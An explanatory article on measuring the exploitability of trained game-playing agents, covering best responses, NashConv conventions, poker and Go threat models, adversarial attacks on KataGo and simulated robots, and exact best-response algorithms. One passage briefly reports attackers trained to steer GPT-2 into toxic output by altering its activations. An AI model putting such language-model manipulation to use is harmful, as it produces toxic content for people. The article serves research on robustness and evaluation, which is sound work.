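# Measuring how exploitable a trained agent is: best responses and attack budgets

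## What exploitability measures

Exploitability is the average amount per game that a player loses to the opponent best able to beat its strategy, beyond the loss that the rules make unavoidable. It is a standard measure of quality in games with hidden information, such as poker, and researchers now apply it to trained agents in many other games. If the players take turns in each seat, nobody can beat a player with zero exploitability in the long run. A trained agent can do well against every opponent it has met and still lose heavily to one built to beat it. Papers often call the agent being measured the victim, and such an opponent the attacker, adversary or exploiter.

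### Policies, hidden information and best responses

A policy (game theorists call it a strategy) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can distinguish. If every probability is 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic, but in many games a good policy has to randomise. A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

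Chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. An information set is the collection of all game states that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. In poker, deals that differ only in the opponent's private cards fall into one information set, so a policy has to treat them all alike. Games with simultaneous moves also have imperfect information. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart et al., 2019), the paper that describes the standard software library for this research, recasts rock-paper-scissors as a game of turns. The first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, and then the second player chooses. The second player cannot tell which of three states the game is in, so the three form a single information set.

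A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. Whoever computes it knows the opponent's full policy, meaning the probability of every action at every information set. But the best response must still be a legal policy, so it can act on its own cards but not on the opponent's. An attacker who could see the opponent's move before choosing would win every game of rock-paper-scissors against any opponent, so its winnings wouldn't measure how exploitable that opponent is.

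By the minimax theorem, a two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each policy in such a pair guarantees the value for its player.

The value can be far from zero. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) includes 3x3 Dark Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a nine-cell board without seeing the other's pieces. Its value for the first player is 1, a certain win. Even the best possible policy loses as the second player, so losing in that position is no sign of a bad policy, and exploitability counts only the losses beyond the value.

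### The formula, and two ways of reporting it

Let u₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average payoff when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, and let u₂ be player 2's, which is the same number with the opposite sign. Let v₁ and v₂ be the value of the game to each player, b₂ a best response by player 2 to π₁, and b₁ a best response by player 1 to π₂. The exploitability of each policy on its own is then

e₁ = v₁ − u₁(π₁, b₂)

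e₂ = v₂ − u₂(b₁, π₂)

The trouble with these expressions is the value, which nobody knows for a large poker game and which is in general as hard to compute as an optimal policy. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, a paper of 2011, remove it by letting the players alternate seats. An agent then has a policy for each seat, and its exploitability is the average of e₁ and e₂. Because v₁ and v₂ sum to zero, they drop out:

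exploitability = (e₁ + e₂) / 2 = [u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂)] / 2

This is what a best responder wins per game when playing half the games in each seat.

NashConv, a closely related quantity, adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response:

NashConv = [u₁(b₁, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)] + [u₂(π₁, b₂) − u₂(π₁, π₂)]

The two subtracted terms are the payoffs the players receive when they play each other. In a zero-sum game these terms cancel, which leaves u₁(b₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, b₂), twice the exploitability above.

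Researchers use "exploitability" for either figure, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, as do *RSD-Poker* (2026) and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, define exploitability as the undivided sum, which gives twice the figure for the same pair of policies. *NashDreamer* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calling the sum NashConv. *StratFormer* (2026) halves OpenSpiel's NashConv, also a sum, to report a per-player figure.

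All of this assumes two players with opposed interests. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out that exploitability is traditionally defined only for that case, and that games with more players need an extended definition.

### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the winner of each game takes 1 point from the loser and a tie scores 0. The value of the game is 0 because the rules are the same for both players. Suppose also that the victim plays rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Three simple attackers get the following results against this victim.

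| Attacker always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Attacker's average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

An attacker can't earn more than 0.25 by mixing the three actions, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the last column. Constant paper is therefore a best response, and the victim's exploitability is 0.25 per game. If both players use this policy, each could gain 0.25 by switching to constant paper, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability, by the averaged definition, is 0.25.

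The same table shows why most measurements of exploitability are lower bounds. An investigator who tried only constant rock against this victim would win nothing on average and could correctly report that the victim's exploitability is at least 0, although the true figure is 0.25. No legal attacker can earn more in expectation than a best response, so any attacker's expected winnings, minus the value of the game, are a lower bound on exploitability. The gap between that bound and the true figure depends on how good the attacker was, which cannot be determined from the winnings alone.

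### Why match results are a different measurement

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, because every reply earns 0 on average. This player also wins nothing on average, even against constant rock, which is as exploitable as a policy in this game can be because it loses 1 per game to constant paper.

Match results can even put the players in the wrong order. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the biased victim of the last example wins 0.25 per game, while the uniform player breaks even. In a tournament among those three, the biased player comes first and the unexploitable uniform player only breaks even. Adding a player who always chooses paper changes the standings. Johanson and colleagues list noise and intransitivity (rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock) among the reasons why a tournament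 winner is hard to interpret.

Trained agents show the same gap. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used A2C, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc hold'em. Leduc is a small form of poker with six cards, two each of jack, queen and king, and two rounds of betting. The agent lost an average of 0.72 per game over 1,024 games against a policy close to equilibrium. Its exact NashConv was 4.78, so a best response alternating seats would win 2.39 per game from it, more than three times what the near-equilibrium policy won. An agent that picks its actions with equal probability has a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play, which the match score did not reveal.

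Match results are still useful. Against weak opposition, a policy that takes risks to punish mistakes may earn far more than an equilibrium policy, which matters to someone trying to win a particular tournament. The two measurements are also somewhat related. Rudolph and colleagues remark that in complex games, even policies with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. But a long winning record against other opponents is weak evidence about what a best response would do.

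### Poker and its units

Much of the work on measuring exploitability uses heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, whose rules Lisý and Bowling (2016) summarize in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. One player puts a forced bet, the big blind, into the pot, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each player receives two private cards from a standard deck, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards are then dealt face up, followed by a second round of betting. A fourth and then a fifth public card are dealt, each followed by another round. When betting, a player may fold and surrender the pot, call by matching the opponent's chips, or raise. If nobody folds, the player who can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. The players swap seats after every hand.

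In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets per round, so a player never has more than three options. In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of dollars from a minimum up to their entire remaining stack. In 2010, the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted blinds of $50 and $100 and stacks of $20,000 for its no-limit game. Each player therefore starts every hand with 200 big blinds and has up to 20,000 possible bet sizes.

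Papers usually report results in thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand, abbreviated as mbb per hand, mb/g or mBB/h. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb in the big-blind seat and 500 in the small-blind seat, an average of 750 mbb per hand. A program with an exploitability above 750 would therefore do better against its worst-case opponent by always folding. Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand. The least exploitable limit program they measured would lose 135 to a best response.

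You can also use always-fold to check which convention a paper uses. Timbers and colleagues list it at 1.50 big blinds per game, twice 750 mbb, because they report NashConv.

### Where the policies come from

Hold'em has too many information sets for a program to compute a separate decision at each, so designers usually solve an abstraction, a smaller version of the game. They group similar hands, give each group one set of action probabilities, and allow only a few bet sizes. During play, the program maps each real situation to the closest one in the smaller game. Johanson (2013) observes in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* that merging bets of $99 and $101 into one of $100 probably makes little difference when the stack is $20,000. With coarser merging, an attacker who plays the full game can exploit distinctions that the victim's policy ignores.

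Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is the usual algorithm for solving the small game. It plays the game against itself over many iterations and keeps a running total, called the regret, of how much more each action at each information set would have earned than the current policy did. In the next iteration, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. The average of the policies over all iterations approaches a Nash equilibrium.

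In self-play, an agent learns by reinforcement from games against itself, typically using a neural network instead of a table. In games with hidden information, the simplest version can cycle between strategies. For example, an agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Rudolph and colleagues warn that the resulting policy can be maximally exploitable. Successful methods therefore add terms that keep the policy partly random and limit how much each update changes it.

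Programs for Go and chess add tree search to a trained network. Before each move, a Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position to a new one, gets the network's estimate of who is winning there, and updates the averages for the moves along the way. The number of visits is the number of positions the program examines before a move. A network playing with 10 visits may choose different moves than the same network with 1,000, so the two are different policies, and an attack on one does not show how exploitable the other is.

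### How the size of the game limits the method

An exact best response has to account for every situation that could arise, so whether anyone can compute one depends mostly on how large the game is.

| Game | Information sets | What is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 936 | Exact exploitability |
| 3x3 Dark Hex and four games of similar size | 6 to 27 million | Exact exploitability, in about 30 to 90 seconds |
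| Heads-up limit hold'em | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | Exact exploitability, with specialised algorithms |
| No-limit hold'em as in the competition since 2010 | 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ | Lower bounds |
| Go | about 10¹⁷⁰ | Lower bounds |

For years researchers had easy access to exact figures only in toy games like Leduc. The figures in the second row come from software that Rudolph and colleagues released and used to test a common belief. Many researchers thought that ordinary policy-gradient methods, a basic family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, fail in games with hidden information, and that algorithms that draw more on game theory were necessary. Over 7,000 training runs in five games, the game-theoretic algorithms failed to beat well-tuned policy-gradient methods on exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that five games, four of them fairly similar, and one limit on training length do not settle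 the matter, but the earlier belief had rested partly on head-to-head results.

Limit hold'em is close to the largest game that exact methods can handle. Johanson counts 3.194 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after merging hands that differ only in which suit is which, which is why some papers give the size as 10¹³ and others as 10¹⁴. Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every information set, which would take 523 terabytes for the full game. Measuring a finished policy's exploitability is easier than solving the game, and became possible in 2011.

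The competition's no-limit game is more than 10¹⁴⁷ times larger, a gap that no improvement in hardware will close. Researchers instead build an attacker and measure its winnings. In poker, the attacker can be a local best response, which tracks the probability of every hand the victim might hold and looks one action ahead. In other games, or where that shortcut works badly, researchers train an attacker by reinforcement learning against the fixed victim. Both methods give lower bounds on exploitability, for the reason the constant-rock attacker illustrated. When the players alternate seats, the game's value is zero, so the attacker's average winnings are the bound.

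Go and chess raise a further difficulty with the measure itself. Their games end in a win, a loss or perhaps a draw, so an exploit that works every time gets the maximum possible score. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is a much better player. They suggest also looking at how hard the exploit was to learn, for example by measuring how much training the attacker needed before it began to win.

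## Deciding what the attacker may know and do

Researchers usually build attackers with less information about the victim than a best response would use. So before measuring exploitability, they have to decide whether the victim may change during the measurement, how much of the victim the attacker can inspect, whether the attacker can practise on earlier versions, how many games it can play and which actions are legal. Researchers call these assumptions a threat model.

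Most of these choices don't change the victim's true exploitability, only how close an attacker can get to it. But if the attacker is allowed to break the rules, its winnings are no longer a lower bound on that exploitability.

### Freezing the victim

Researchers normally hold the victim's policy fixed. The victim may still randomise its actions, but the probabilities it uses in a given situation never change. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers against simulated robots that wrestle, take penalty kicks and block each other's path. They justify keeping the victim fixed by arguing that developers commonly deploy trained models with static weights, and that standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

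Freezing also simplifies the mathematics. Let T(s, a, v) give the probabilities of the next state when the game is in state s, the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v. If the victim always draws v from the same distribution π(· | s), the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(· | s)

The remaining problem has one player, and the best response is its optimal solution. An attacker that has the victim's policy can in principle calculate T′. An attacker without the policy doesn't know T′, even if it knows the rules perfectly, and has to learn by playing.

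The frozen policy includes everything that affects the victim's moves, not just the network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the latest network playing without search, by luring it into passing too early. When they stopped the victim from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the same network. A second attacker, trained against the patched victim, won by capturing a large ring of the victim's stones.

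### How much of the victim the attacker can see

With white-box access, an attacker can read the victim's weights and internal activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to a decision). With grey-box access, the attacker can run the network on any input and read the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's actions.

Poker methods need information that these labels don't quite capture. An opponent at the table sees only the action the victim takes with its actual cards. To track the victim's likely hands, local best response needs the probability that the victim would have taken that action with each of the 1,326 two-card hands. It also needs the victim's response, with each hand, to every bet the attacker is considering. Lisý and Bowling estimate that an attacker considering n bet sizes needs up to 1,326n + 1 times the computation of an ordinary hand,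 or nearly 4,000 times for three sizes.

Some poker programs choose at random how to map a real bet onto their smaller game, so they can't supply exact probabilities for their moves. Lisý and Bowling instead query the program repeatedly and average the answers. The victim's actual move must then come from an independent draw. If it reused a draw the attacker had already seen, the attacker would know something about the move that no legal opponent could.

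In practice, this much access usually depends on the program's designers. Johanson and colleagues measured competition programs with the designers' help. Lisý and Bowling approached the teams behind the top three no-limit programs of 2016, but only two could take part before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling therefore had no measurement of the winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its designers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

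Approximate best response, the trained attacker of Timbers and colleagues, uses the victim's policy while it searches. In games with hidden information, it also needs the exact probability of every possible hidden state, given what the victim has done so far, so it works only where the full list of those states fits in memory. The attacker searches from states sampled from that distribution rather than from the true state, which would amount to seeing the victim's cards.

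Wang and colleagues gave their Go attackers grey-box access. The attackers could evaluate KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, so they started from random networks instead of copies of the victim. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access, and KataGo is open source. The attackers used this access to predict KataGo's replies during their own tree search. When the victim searched 8 positions per move, simulating its search exactly instead of assuming it didn't search raised the first attacker's win rate from 15% to 88%. Exact simulation takes a lot of compute, though, and that version won only 8% of games when the victim searched 16 positions per move.

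Gleave and colleagues assumed much less. Their attackers had unlimited black-box access to actions sampled from the victim's policy but could not see its weights or activations. Each robot saw the positions of its opponent's joints, but only because the game shows them to both players. An attacker may also see less of the game itself, as in *SUB-PLAY* (2024), where the attackers receive partial observations while the victims see the complete state.

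The table lists what each method takes for granted. In every row the victim is frozen and the attacker plays legally.

| Method | What the attacker needs from the victim | Training games against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response, as run by Johanson and colleagues | The whole strategy: the probability of every action at every information set | None |
| Local best response, from Lisý and Bowling | Action probabilities for each of 1,326 hands, at every decision in the hand and for every bet considered | None, but many hands to estimate its winnings |
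| Approximate best response, from Timbers and colleagues | The victim's policy during search and the exact distribution over hidden states | Many |
| Go attackers of Wang and colleagues | The network's output on any position, and published checkpoints from earlier in training | Many |
| Simulated-robot attackers of Gleave and colleagues | Only the actions it takes in play | Unlimited in principle; 20 million time steps in practice |

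### Earlier versions and the number of games

A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved partway through training. An attacker learns little if it loses every game, so it helps to begin against early, weak checkpoints. KataGo's developers have released its entire training history, so Wang and colleagues could start each attacker against an early checkpoint and move it to a later one once it won often enough. For the second attacker, they then let the victim search more.

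Timbers and colleagues' attacker learned to beat a chess network trained on 50,000 batches of data, but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. They believe that it never won against those versions and so had nothing to learn from. Practice against the 50,000-batch version might have given it its first wins, so the failure is weak evidence that the later networks were hard to exploit. Whether to let the attacker train against earlier checkpoints depends on whose attack the investigator wants to imitate, since normally only the developer of a proprietary system has access to them.

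The number of games matters for the same reason. The robot attackers trained for 20 million time steps, while their victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion. An outsider who reaches a victim through a company's online interface may face a cap or a fee long before 20 million steps. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an attacker that gets only 5,000 environment steps, which it uses to train an imitation of the victim. A report should also count training games separately from the games that score the finished attacker, because more scoring games make the estimate of its winnings more precise without improving the attacker.

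### Keeping the attacker to legal play

Many published attacks on reinforcement-learning agents instead alter what the victim sees. In the white-box attack of the 2025 study, the attacker reads the victim's policy and adds a small disturbance to the victim's observation, chosen to make the victim's preferred action as unlikely as possible. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures how far such disturbances reduce a victim's reward. These results are relevant to sensor tampering, but they aren't lower bounds on exploitability, because no player in the game could make those changes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of driving, where a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by moving but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

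A change to the board can also break the rules. Wang and colleagues discuss an attack on KataGo that adds two stones to a position and makes the program play badly. They point out that an attacker who can place the victim's stones could more simply make it resign.

The investigator also has to say which rules apply. The early-pass attack on KataGo wins under the Tromp-Taylor rules, computer Go rules that count stones a human player would remove as dead. KataGo had trained under those rules and Wang and colleagues had configured it to use them, so the wins were legal. Timbers and colleagues found a similar exploit in their own Go program and acknowledge that human players would have scored those games as wins for the victim.

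In the robot sumo game, the victims trained under rules that gave a robot a draw if it fell before its opponent touched it. When measuring attacks, Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an attacker could win by confusing its opponent without contact. Their sumo figures therefore apply to a slightly different game from the one the victims had learned.

### How much extra access is worth

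Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) compared levels of access directly in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*. They trained 20 victims to play a simulated football game in which each side controls eleven players, then trained four kinds of attacker against each victim for 50 million time steps. The first, a black-box attacker, saw only the game, as in the robot experiments. The second also saw the victim's current action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the game and activations from the last shared layer of the victim's network. The fourth saw all of this.

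All three attackers with inside information outscored the black-box attacker. One-sided t-tests gave p-values of 0.006 for the attacker with action probabilities and value estimates, 0.00001 for the one with activations, and 0.00002 for the one with all of these. The two with access to activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million. They also finished with higher scores, so the black-box results were looser lower bounds on the same victims' exploitability.

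This was still legal play because both sides in the football game see the whole field, so the activations contained nothing that a best response couldn't have worked out from the victim's policy. In poker, the activations would depend on the victim's private cards, so an attacker that read the activations during a hand would be cheating. A poker investigator can use white-box access to reconstruct the victim's policy, but not to see its cards during play.

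Inside information helped less in other experiments. Casper and colleagues also trained attackers to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce toxic text by altering its activations. After 90,000 steps, nine attackers that could read the activations were ahead of nine that couldn't, but by 150,000 steps the two groups were about level. In a separate test on a simulated running robot, training against a white-box attacker made the robot no more robust than training against a black-box one. The football victims had trained for only 50 million steps, so the tenfold saving may not hold for much stronger agents.

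Casper and colleagues conclude that outside auditors may need white-box access, rather than only black-box access through an online interface, for a thorough evaluation. They also see white-box methods as an advantage for defenders, since developers can usually inspect their own models and outsiders usually can't.

### The objection that full knowledge overstates the danger

A measurement that assumes the attacker can inspect the victim may look too pessimistic if outsiders usually can't. Johanson and colleagues, for example, thought that an adversary who didn't know the complete strategy in advance was unlikely to win the 135 mbb per hand that a best response wins against their least exploitable program.

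A player can notice within a few hundred games of rock-paper-scissors that an opponent plays rock half the time. In limit hold'em, however, almost none of the information sets will come up in any one match, and a hand that ends in a fold reveals no cards. An opponent who had to learn the policy by playing against it would lose money while learning and would never see most of the policy.

The objection is sound if the goal is to forecast what a particular opponent will win. But an attacker can find a weakness in one system and use it against another, so a victim isn't necessarily safe just because nobody can read its policy.

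Wang and colleagues tested this with the attacker that captures rings of stones. It had trained only against KataGo, and they played it against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would have made. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%. These rates are low, but this attacker loses to amateurs, and even the best human players almost never beat either program.

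A human expert, one of the paper's authors, did much better after studying records of the attacker's games and learning to play the method without a computer's help. The player first builds a small group of stones and gets the program to surround it. The player then surrounds the program's ring and captures it before the program moves to save it. On KGS, an online Go server, the expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a custom version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large handicap. The method also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move, and other people have since used it against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo.

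The expert had no access to the KGS program's weights or network outputs, and hadn't collected a large number of its games to learn from. So an opponent can exploit a serious weakness in a program without knowing its complete strategy. Fifteen games are too few to determine the exact win rate, but the 95% interval starts at about 68%, which is high enough to conclude that the expert could beat the program regularly.

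The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that both programs share a weakness with KataGo, and the human wins confirm this. The matches give no useful lower bound on either program's exploitability, because an attacker that wins 6% of its games is losing heavily and exploitability can't be negative.

Finding the weakness in the first place still took grey-box access to KataGo, its published checkpoints and a great deal of computation. It would be much harder for an outsider who could see only a proprietary program's moves and had no similar system to practise on. Open-source programs make that situation less common in Go than it may be elsewhere.

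Attacks also do not always transfer, even between versions of one program. The early-pass attacker's win rate against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to around 22% as the attacker trained against KataGo's latest network. The ring attack worked against that checkpoint but poorly against a much earlier one. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar difficulty with altered observations, where disturbances computed on a substitute policy tend to overfit that policy and often fail against the real victim.

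None of this tests the claim by Johanson and colleagues, which was about an amount of money in poker. The Go weakness is a single pattern that a person can learn and repeat, but the 135 mbb may be the sum of small mistakes across a vast number of situations. If so, an opponent who doesn't know the agent's strategy might win only a little of it. To find out what a particular outsider could win, an investigator would have to build an attacker with that outsider's access and budget, and report its winnings alongside the figure for full knowledge.

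### When the victim can adapt

A frozen victim doesn't learn from its losses, so it keeps making the same mistake. If the victim can learn during the attack, it might correct the mistake, and an exploit that wins every game at first may win only a few in total.

Learning during a match can also make a victim easier to beat. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player who lost 0.25 per game to constant paper now adapts by always choosing the move that beats the opponent's previous one. After the opponent plays paper, the player chooses scissors, so the opponent plays rock and wins. An opponent who knows the rule can win every game after the first.

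To measure the exploitability of a player that keeps learning during a match, an investigator can treat the whole match as one long game and the learning rule as a fixed policy for it. The usual definitions then apply, but the game is far larger, and the attacker has to consider how each move will change the victim's later behaviour. The exploitability measured for the frozen policy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the adaptive player would lose.

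More often, developers retrain a victim between measurements. Gleave and colleagues did this with a robot whose task was to run past a blocker. Further training against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the robot lost its ability to handle a normal opponent. A version trained against both kinds of opponent kept more of that ability, although the normal blocker beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%. They then trained new attackers against the two retrained robots, and these attackers won at least as often as the original had. The new attackers tripped the robot by lying on the ground, whereas the original had made it fall without touching it.

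KataGo went through a similar cycle. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the existing attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000, still by capturing rings. The defence had improved, since the attacker no longer won most of its games and needed more training for each gain than before. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. But testing with only the old attacker would have suggested that the developers had already fixed the weakness.

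## Computing an exact best response

If the game is small enough and the victim's whole policy is available, an investigator can calculate the best response directly instead of training an attacker. Counterfactual regret minimization needs many passes through the game because both players' policies keep changing, but *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains that a single pass is enough when one player's policy is fixed.

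### The algorithm

Picture the game as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is a player's action or a chance event such as a deal, and each path ends in a payoff. The responder is the player looking for a best response. Johanson and colleagues describe the conventional calculation, which visits every state once:

1. Going down the tree, give each state a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of all the chance events and all the victim's actions on the way to it. The victim's part of this product is called its reach probability.
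2. At each ending, multiply the responder's payoff by the weight. If the responder can't tell several endings apart, add their results together.
3. Coming back up, add the values of the branches wherever chance or the victim acts. There is no need to average them, because the weights already contain the probabilities.
4. At each of the responder's information sets, find the total value of each action over all the states in the set. Choose the action with the largest total and pass that total up the tree.

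Step 4 in symbols, for an information set I and an action a, is

V(I) = maxₐ V(I, a)

where V(I, a) is the sum of the values of every ending and every later information set that can come next after a. The value that arrives at the root is what a best responder earns per game in that seat, and the chosen actions are the best response itself. The investigator then repeats the calculation for the other seat.

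The weights leave out the responder's own action probabilities. A responder who never forgets anything has taken the same actions on the way to every state in an information set, so including those probabilities would multiply every action's total by the same number and leave the choice unchanged. The calculation has to work backward from the end of the game because the value of an early action depends on what the responder will do later. For example, a bet may be good only if the responder then folds to a raise.

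### Kuhn poker by hand

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through on paper. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes 1 and receives one card. The first player either checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends the game, or bet 1, and then the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. With best play on both sides, the second player wins 1/18 per game on average.

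Suppose the victim plays first and always bets. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, and the victim bets with probability 1 in all of them, so each state after the bet has a weight of 1/6. A responder with the queen could be facing the jack or the king. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, for a weighted total of 2/6 − 2/6 = 0. Folding loses the ante in both states, for a weighted total of −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3. The calculation is the same for the other two cards.

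| Responder's card | Total for folding | Total for calling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −2/3 | Fold, −1/3 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 | Call, 0 |
| King | −1/3 | +2/3 | Call, +2/3 |

The responder holds each card a third of the time. Its best choices earn −1 with the jack, 0 with the queen and +2 with the king, for an average of 1/3 per game. The second player would average 1/18 if both players played optimally, so the first player's exploitability is 1/3 − 1/18 = 5/18, or about 0.28 per game.

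The weights matter more when the victim's action depends on its card. Suppose the victim still always bets the king but bets the jack only a quarter of the time. When the responder holds the queen, the state where the victim holds the king keeps its weight of 1/6, while the state where it holds the jack falls to 1/24. Calling now totals 2/24 − 8/24 = −6/24, and folding totals −5/24, so the responder should fold. Calling and folding are equally good when the victim bets the jack a third of the time.

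Suppose the same agent plays second, betting after every check and calling every bet. The responder moves first and may have to decide twice, so the algorithm solves the later decision first. After the responder has checked and the victim has bet, the responder should fold the jack and lose 1, call with the queen and break even on average, or call with the king and win 2. An opening check therefore averages −1, 0 and +2 with the three cards. An opening bet, which the victim always calls, averages −2, 0 and +2. So the responder checks with the jack, can do either with the others, and again earns 1/3 per game. The first seat is worth −1/18 to the responder, so the agent's exploitability as second player is 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18. Averaging this with its exploitability of 5/18 as first player gives 1/3, which is what the responder wins per game when the players alternate seats.

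### The mistake of choosing against each hidden card

A common programming error is to take the maximum in each state before adding over the information set, instead of after. In the first example, this error would let a responder holding the queen choose separately against each hidden card. The responder would call against the jack and fold against the king, averaging (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 instead of 0. It would still fold with the jack and call with the king, so its overall average would become (−1 + 1/2 + 2)/3 = 1/2.

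After subtracting the value of the game, that gives an exploitability of 4/9 instead of 5/18. No legal policy can achieve 4/9, because this responder sees the victim's card. The error can make a nearly perfect policy look badly exploitable, but it can never make a victim look safer than it is, because a sum of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums.

Testing the code on a policy whose exploitability is known is a simple way to catch such mistakes. *BluffJAX* (2026), which introduces a set of imperfect-information games for the JAX numerical library, reports that a policy choosing uniformly among its legal actions has an exploitability of 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc. The Kuhn figure is easy to confirm by hand, since a best responder to this policy wins an average of 1/2 per game when moving first and 5/12 when moving second, and the mean of the two is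 11/24, or 0.4583. A program that outputs 0.9167 for this policy is computing NashConv, which is the sum of the two values.

More thorough tests compare the program with a slower method. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, so there are only 64 deterministic policies, and at least one of them must be a best response. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, used this brute-force enumeration on small games to check a recursive best-response program, which they then used to check a faster evaluator on larger games. They also built poker hands whose values they could work out in advance. In one, a player holds the fourth seven on a board with three sevens and a king. That player wins whichever of the 44 possible last cards appears, so the value must be half the pot.

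### How exact measurement reached limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. Visiting them all at three billion per second would take about ten years. Johanson and colleagues reduced the computation with four changes that keep the answer exact.

The first change is to walk a tree of public states. A public state is everything that both players know, which in poker means the betting so far and the cards on the table. Each public state contains up to 1,326 information sets for each player, one for every two-card hand. The victim can't see the responder's hand, so the victim's action probabilities don't depend on it, but the conventional method looks them up again for each hand the responder could hold. In the Kuhn example, a program can look up once how often the victim bets with each card and use those frequencies for all three of the responder's cards.

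The program of Johanson and colleagues therefore visits each public state once. It passes down a list of the victim's reach probabilities, one for each possible hand, and returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. Where the responder acts, it takes the maximum separately for each of the responder's hands. The program does the same arithmetic as before in a different order, but avoids up to 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups, which helps because a large strategy can take up many gigabytes and sit on a disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster in practice.

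The second change speeds up the evaluation of showdowns. With five cards on the table, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, so comparing every pair of opposing hands takes more than a million comparisons. But a showdown depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the program sorts the hands by strength and goes through the responder's from weakest to strongest. Two markers in the victim's sorted list separate the hands that lose to the responder's current hand, those that tie and those that win. For each new responder hand, the program only has to move the markers up the list.

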